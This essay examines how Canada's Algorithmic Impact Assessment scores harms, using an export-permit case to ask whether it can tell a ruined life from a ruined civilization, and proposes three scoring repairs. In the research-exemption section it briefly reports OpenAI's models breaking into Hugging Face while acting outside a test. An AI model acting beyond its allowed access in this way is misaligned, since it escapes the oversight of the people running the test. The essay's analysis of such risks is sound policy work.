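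The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). In *The precipice* (2020), he divides these catastrophes into extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form.

Ord describes all three as getting locked into a bad set of futures. People often use "lock-in" more narrowly, for institutions or values so entrenched that later generations can't change them. One example is a world government that monitors everyone, controls every weapon and trains its own successors. Its subjects might live long and healthy lives, so a score based on deaths and dollar losses could fail to register the harm. A self-assessment would be even less useful, because the officials completing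 it would work for the regime.

According to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the collapse of civilization counts as existential only if it is global and humanity never fully recovers. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would therefore not qualify if the survivors fully rebuilt civilization, even though the deaths would be irreversible. An official could truthfully answer "Irreversible" for either that pandemic or a permanent global collapse.

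In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares definitions based on what eventually happens with definitions based on what people could expect at the time. Suppose a pandemic leaves its survivors with an even chance of rebuilding. Under the first kind of definition, it might take centuries to learn whether this was an existential catastrophe, while under the second, losing half the expected value of the future might already be enough. Someone who has to complete an assessment before launch can't be sure whether survivors would rebuild, so only the second kind is much help to them.

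### An export permit as a test case

Suppose companies need a permit to export sensitive biological goods. A department's software checks each application against the department's records and recommends that an official approve or refuse it. Almost every permit is harmless, but in rare cases a wrong approval could contribute to a pandemic.

The software would normally need an AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists export permits among its examples of decisions in the 2025 text of the questionnaire. The software could be exempt if it only applies clear legal criteria, with no judgement involved. The Secretariat also excludes national security systems, which might include this one, but it wants departments to follow as many of the requirements as they safely can and thinks they could complete and publish an AIA in some of these cases.

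The dangerous mistake here is wrongly approving a permit, which makes several of the directive's safeguards nearly useless. The exporter won't appeal because it got what it wanted. The more detailed explanations required at Levels III and IV are for clients whom the department refuses or takes action against. Cancelling the permit a month later won't bring the goods back.

Under the official maximum scores, the form could give the software at most 8 points for decision and 52 for impact because of this danger. This is a generous estimate, because some impact points, such as those for major effects on staff, have nothing to do with a pandemic.

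| | Points | Share of 169 | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks for decision and impact | 60 | 36% | II |
| Lowest score for Level III | 86 | 51% | III |
| Lowest score for Level IV | 128 | 76% | IV |

The project, system, algorithm and data areas offer another 109 points. The software needs 26 of them to reach Level III and 68, or 62%, to reach Level IV. Many of these points depend on things like whether the algorithm is a trade secret or whether the data come from several sources. A few are more relevant, such as those for a system that malicious actors are especially likely to exploit.

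An official could also answer "Irreversible", "Most impacts are perpetual" and "Very high impact" for benefit software that could wrongly take away someone's disability income for life. This software may score higher than the permit software, because it uses more personal information and is more likely to serve groups that the form describes as "equity denied". The difference might narrow if the permit software's data have a higher security classification.

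If both systems got 60 points for decision and impact and 30 from the other areas, each would score 90, or 53%, and be at Level III. A human would then have to make the final decision under both the 2023 directive and the 2024 proposal. But a department with enough mitigation points would get the 15% deduction, lowering the score to 76.5, or 45%. That is Level II, where the software could approve permits by itself.

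### Can the AIA tell a ruined life from a ruined civilization?

The argument that it can't has six premises:

- The AIA covers decisions about clients.
- A ruined life and a ruined civilization get the same top answers.
- No question counts the people affected.
- The tool adds up the points.
- Unknown answers get the lowest score.
- Research and test systems are exempt.

The focus on clients limits which systems need an AIA, but an official can still consider some harms to other people. The reversibility and duration questions are about impacts "resulting from the decision", and the health question is about "individuals". Harm to the victims of a pandemic fits both descriptions. Another question covers individuals being "wrongfully included", which arguably describes an exporter who shouldn't have got a permit. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to gather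 information on potential impacts on clients before they start, so an official could easily think only of the exporters.

The limit on systems is stricter. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines clients as individuals or businesses, and only encourages voluntary compliance for AI that supports policy decisions. A minister could therefore use AI for advice on a pandemic response without an AIA, while software that issues fishing licences might need one. The directive also covers the Department of National Defence but not the Canadian Armed Forces, which aren't legally a department.

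The top answers are the same for a ruined life as for a ruined civilization. An official can explain the difference in the text box for outsiders to read, but the explanation can't trigger any safeguard.

The premise about counting people is also true, and adding a question about clients wouldn't fix the problem. If 200 companies export these goods, the system has 200 clients, but a pandemic could affect billions of people who aren't clients.

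The permit software could still reach Level IV when the points are added, but largely because of features unrelated to the danger from a wrong approval. If the department replaced a secret algorithm with an open one and used fewer data sources, the level could fall even though a wrong approval would be just as dangerous.

The rule on unknown answers matters less if officials already know that a wrong approval could contribute to a pandemic, because they can then answer the questions even if they think that outcome is very unlikely. The rule does more damage when they can't judge whether a harm is possible. It doesn't cover harms that nobody has thought of, because an official wouldn't choose "unknown" for those. Christian Sandvig worried mainly about unforeseen harms, but allowed in testimony published by openparliament.ca that an assessment might still make developers think more carefully.

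Some research is also exempt. A pilot needs an AIA if its results contribute to decisions about real clients, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat exempts other experiments to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring new technology. That is reasonable if a test can only harm clients through a decision. It makes less sense for AI that can act outside the test, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk damaging public trust* describes an internal review that suggested the government consider whether and how to control AI experiments before deployment.

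The premises therefore support only a narrower conclusion, that the score alone can't show whether the worst outcome is one ruined life or the end of civilization. An assessor can still record a civilizational outcome in the AIA's text boxes, and a system that could cause one might reach a high impact level.

### Cox on risk matrices

Some of these problems are common to most scoring methods. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical grids combining ratings of likelihood and severity could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. One reason was "range compression", in which very different risks get the same rating. The AIA's top answers likewise give the same rating to a lifelong loss of benefits and a pandemic.

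A grid can also put a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose it has only two grades for likelihood and two for damage, divided at 50%:

| Hazard | Chance | Share of property destroyed | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 40% | 40% | 16% | Low, because both numbers are below 50% |
| Flood | 60% | 10% | 6% | Medium, because one number is above 50% |

The fire has the larger expected loss but the lower rating. Cox showed that when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common, such errors can make a grid "worse than useless", meaning that it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic and everyday harms tend to follow this pattern. For example, officials often see misprinted letters but may never have seen a permit contribute to a pandemic.

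The AIA has no separate scale for likelihood, so it isn't a risk matrix, and Cox's result about comparing pairs doesn't directly apply to it. That result applies better to the CNIL's grid for data protection. Cox's criticism of ambiguous inputs applies to both. When a harm is uncertain, two careful people can rate its severity differently because one considers the usual result, which for the permit software is a late shipment, and the other considers the worst result, which is a pandemic.

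Despite these defects, a rough matrix can start a discussion or identify obvious priorities. Cox advised using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them. But when a government attaches rules to a score, those rules take effect whether or not anyone reads the explanation.

### The case for leaving the AIA as it is

Defenders of the AIA can point out that its official purpose is broader than fairness to clients. The directive, as published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, aims to reduce risks to "clients, federal institutions and Canadian society". The AIA's web page includes communities and ecosystems among the affected interests. The 2025 questions are mostly about what "could" or "may" happen, so an official has good reason to mention a rare pandemic.

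The questions fit this purpose less well. Impact on communities has no separate rating, and the top duration answer, "Most impacts are perpetual", doesn't literally fit the permit software because most export permits have no lasting effect on anyone.

The fourth review's draft list of unacceptable uses was more promising, since it came with a call to consider cumulative impacts and risks to democracy. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat planned to put the list in an appendix to a different directive. In its *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*, the Secretariat noted that the bans could apply outside administrative decisions, so they might have covered systems that don't need an AIA.

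The draft would have been hard to apply to the permit software. It ruled out AI that posed "undue risks to clients and client groups", but most victims of a pandemic would be neither. It also ruled out AI that could negatively affect individuals' human rights. This second rule would cover a pandemic, but if read literally, it would also ban any benefit software that might make a serious mistake.

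The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's autumn 2024 draft of the questionnaire would have asked departments to check their systems against this appendix, but the spring 2025 text dropped the question. The Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), which was supposed to contain the appendix, came out in October 2025 without it. It does have an appendix on unacceptable uses of government networks and devices.

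Another defence is that a tool for administrative fairness doesn't need to measure extinction. Governments have separate laws and experts for export control and dangerous biological goods, and the AIA doesn't replace them. An official who handles benefit claims is unlikely to judge pandemic risk well, and questions about it might distract from the wrongful refusals of benefits that happen every week.

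I think this defence is largely right about the form's purpose, but it depends on someone else assessing the larger danger. If the export-control experts assume the AIA has covered the software, and the software team assumes the experts have covered the goods, nobody will examine how the two interact. The official name for Level II, "moderate impact", could encourage this mistake. The safety cases AIGS Canada proposed could help close this gap.

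A more accurate score might not change much in practice either, because Level IV adds so little to Level III.

### Many small harms

In the permit example, one bad decision sets off the disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of a sudden AI catastrophe "decisive" and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative account, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and the erosion of economic and political structures, gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

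Scoring each automated system separately could miss an irreversible outcome that many systems cause together. Suppose a society has 100 units of resilience and needs at least 50 to recover from a major cyberattack. Sixty systems, each run by a different department, remove one unit apiece, which leaves 40, too few to recover. Withdrawing any one system would raise the total only to 41, so every department can truthfully answer that its own system does little harm and that removing it wouldn't make recovery possible.

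The real process would be harder to measure because the harms could interact. One agency's software might wrongly flag people for fraud, a second agency might use the flag to refuse them housing, and a bank might use it to refuse them credit. Each decision could be reversible by itself, but a person subject to all three may be unable to reverse any of them.

Kasirzadeh's account describes how a catastrophe could happen but doesn't show that one is likely. Societies also adapt to gradual problems, and sixty small harms might each prompt a correction. But work on other global risks supports the idea. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue that when complex systems collapse, vulnerabilities and exposures may contribute more to existential risk than the hazards that strike them. On that view, an assessor who looks only for hazards could miss most of the danger.

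Published AIAs could help here if a central team had the job of combining their results, because the AIA scores each system separately. The 2025 questionnaire covers who developed a system and whether the department has a non-automated alternative if the system fails for a long time. The team could count how many departments depend on the same supplier and have no alternative. If forty did, one fault could stop forty services at once, even if every system was at Level I or II. This count would still leave out private companies and most government work that doesn't involve decisions about clients.

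### Three possible repairs

Three changes to the AIA could make it more sensitive to permanent harm. The first would assign Level IV to any system with the answer "Irreversible", regardless of its total score or any mitigation deduction. The second would give unknown answers the highest score. The third would multiply impact points by the number of people affected.

The table applies the first two changes to the earlier examples, which scored 90 points each. In the last column, officials don't know how to answer the eight impact questions that have four answers. If those answers are worth 1 to 4 points each, as assumed before, the current rule takes away 24 points.

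| Rule | Lifelong loss of benefits | Export permits, pandemic considered | Export permits, answers unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AIA | 90, Level III | 90, Level III | 66, Level II |
| "Irreversible" means Level IV | Level IV | Level IV | 66, Level II |
| Unknown scores highest | 90, Level III | 90, Level III | 90, Level III |
| Both changes | Level IV | Level IV | Level IV |

#### A gate on "Irreversible"

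The gate works only if an official chooses the answer that triggers it. The current rule changes an unknown answer to "Reversible", so the permit software stays at Level II. Even when the gate works, it treats the permit software and the benefit software alike. That may be acceptable, since a lifelong loss of income is serious enough to deserve strong safeguards.

False alarms would be a bigger problem. Almost any system could make someone miss a funeral or a job interview, and those losses are irreversible. If all these systems went to Level IV, the Treasury Board would have to approve each one under the 2023 rules, and its ministers would have less time for the dangerous ones. A narrower gate could require both "Irreversible" and "Very high impact" on at least one interest. This would exclude trivial losses, in line with Sunstein's view that permanence should make a serious harm count for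 more.

A gate would also give departments a stronger reason to understate harm. At present, choosing "Difficult to reverse" instead of "Irreversible" probably lowers the score by one point. With a gate, it could save a department months of waiting for approval. Even without this incentive, none of the four departmental assessments compared earlier contained either answer.

Delay can be dangerous too. If the new software notices suspicious orders better than tired officials do, a long wait for its approval could let through a shipment it would have caught.

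#### Multiplying by the number of people

Multiplication would finally separate a ruined life from a ruined civilization. These examples use invented numbers of people:

| Harm | Impact points | People affected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong loss of benefits | 52 | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| Pandemic after a wrong approval | 52 | 1 billion | 52 billion |
| Confusing tax letter | 10 | 30 million | 300 million |

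The pandemic scores 200,000 times as much as the loss of benefits. But the tax letter also scores over 1,000 times as much, so multiplying wrongly ranks a slight annoyance to millions above ruin for thousands. The products also don't fit a 169-point scale, so the Secretariat would need new boundaries for the impact levels.

The table leaves out likelihood. Suppose the 5,000 people are almost certain to lose their benefits, while the chance that the permit software contributes to a pandemic is 1 in 10 million. The expected number of people affected by the pandemic is then 100, and its score falls to 5,200, one-fiftieth of the score for lost benefits. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 100,000 and the score is 5.2 million, 20 times the score for lost benefits. The two scores are equal at a chance of 1 in 200,000. Nobody has the experience to tell which of these estimates is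 most accurate, yet the choice determines which system gets more scrutiny.

Counting future people makes the result even more sensitive. Bostrom (2013) observes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a relatively small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. If extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives, a 1 in 10 million chance of it is an expected loss of a million lives, and the permit software again scores far above the benefit software. People who accept these theories may think this ranking is right. Others will worry that anyone who can imagine a route to extinction could make a system outrank every system with proven harms.

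A department could easily game the number by choosing where to stop counting. If it counted only the 200 exporters, the permit software would score 10,400. Requiring outside experts to estimate the wider effects would make gaming harder, but it would take time, and the experts might disagree by a factor of thousands.

#### Scoring unknown answers highest

Giving unknown answers the highest score would move the permit software from Level II to Level III, so a human would have to decide on each permit. It would also give departments a reason to investigate before launch, in keeping with Arrow and Fisher's argument for learning before making an irreversible choice.

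A harmless new system, such as a program that sorts applications for parking permits, would also gain the 24 points if its department hadn't yet studied its effects. That is more than half the width of an impact level. Officials could avoid the extra points by doing the research, or by choosing "Reversible" without being sure. Requiring evidence for mild answers would discourage such guesses, but the department would have to collect the evidence and someone would have to check it.

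If benefit software wrongly refuses one claim in a hundred, a trial on a few thousand cases will probably reveal it. A one in 10 million risk of disaster per export permit is much harder to rule out. If the risk were the same and independent for each permit, the department would have to issue about 30 million permits without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk was below that level. With only 200 exporters, it would never issue that many.
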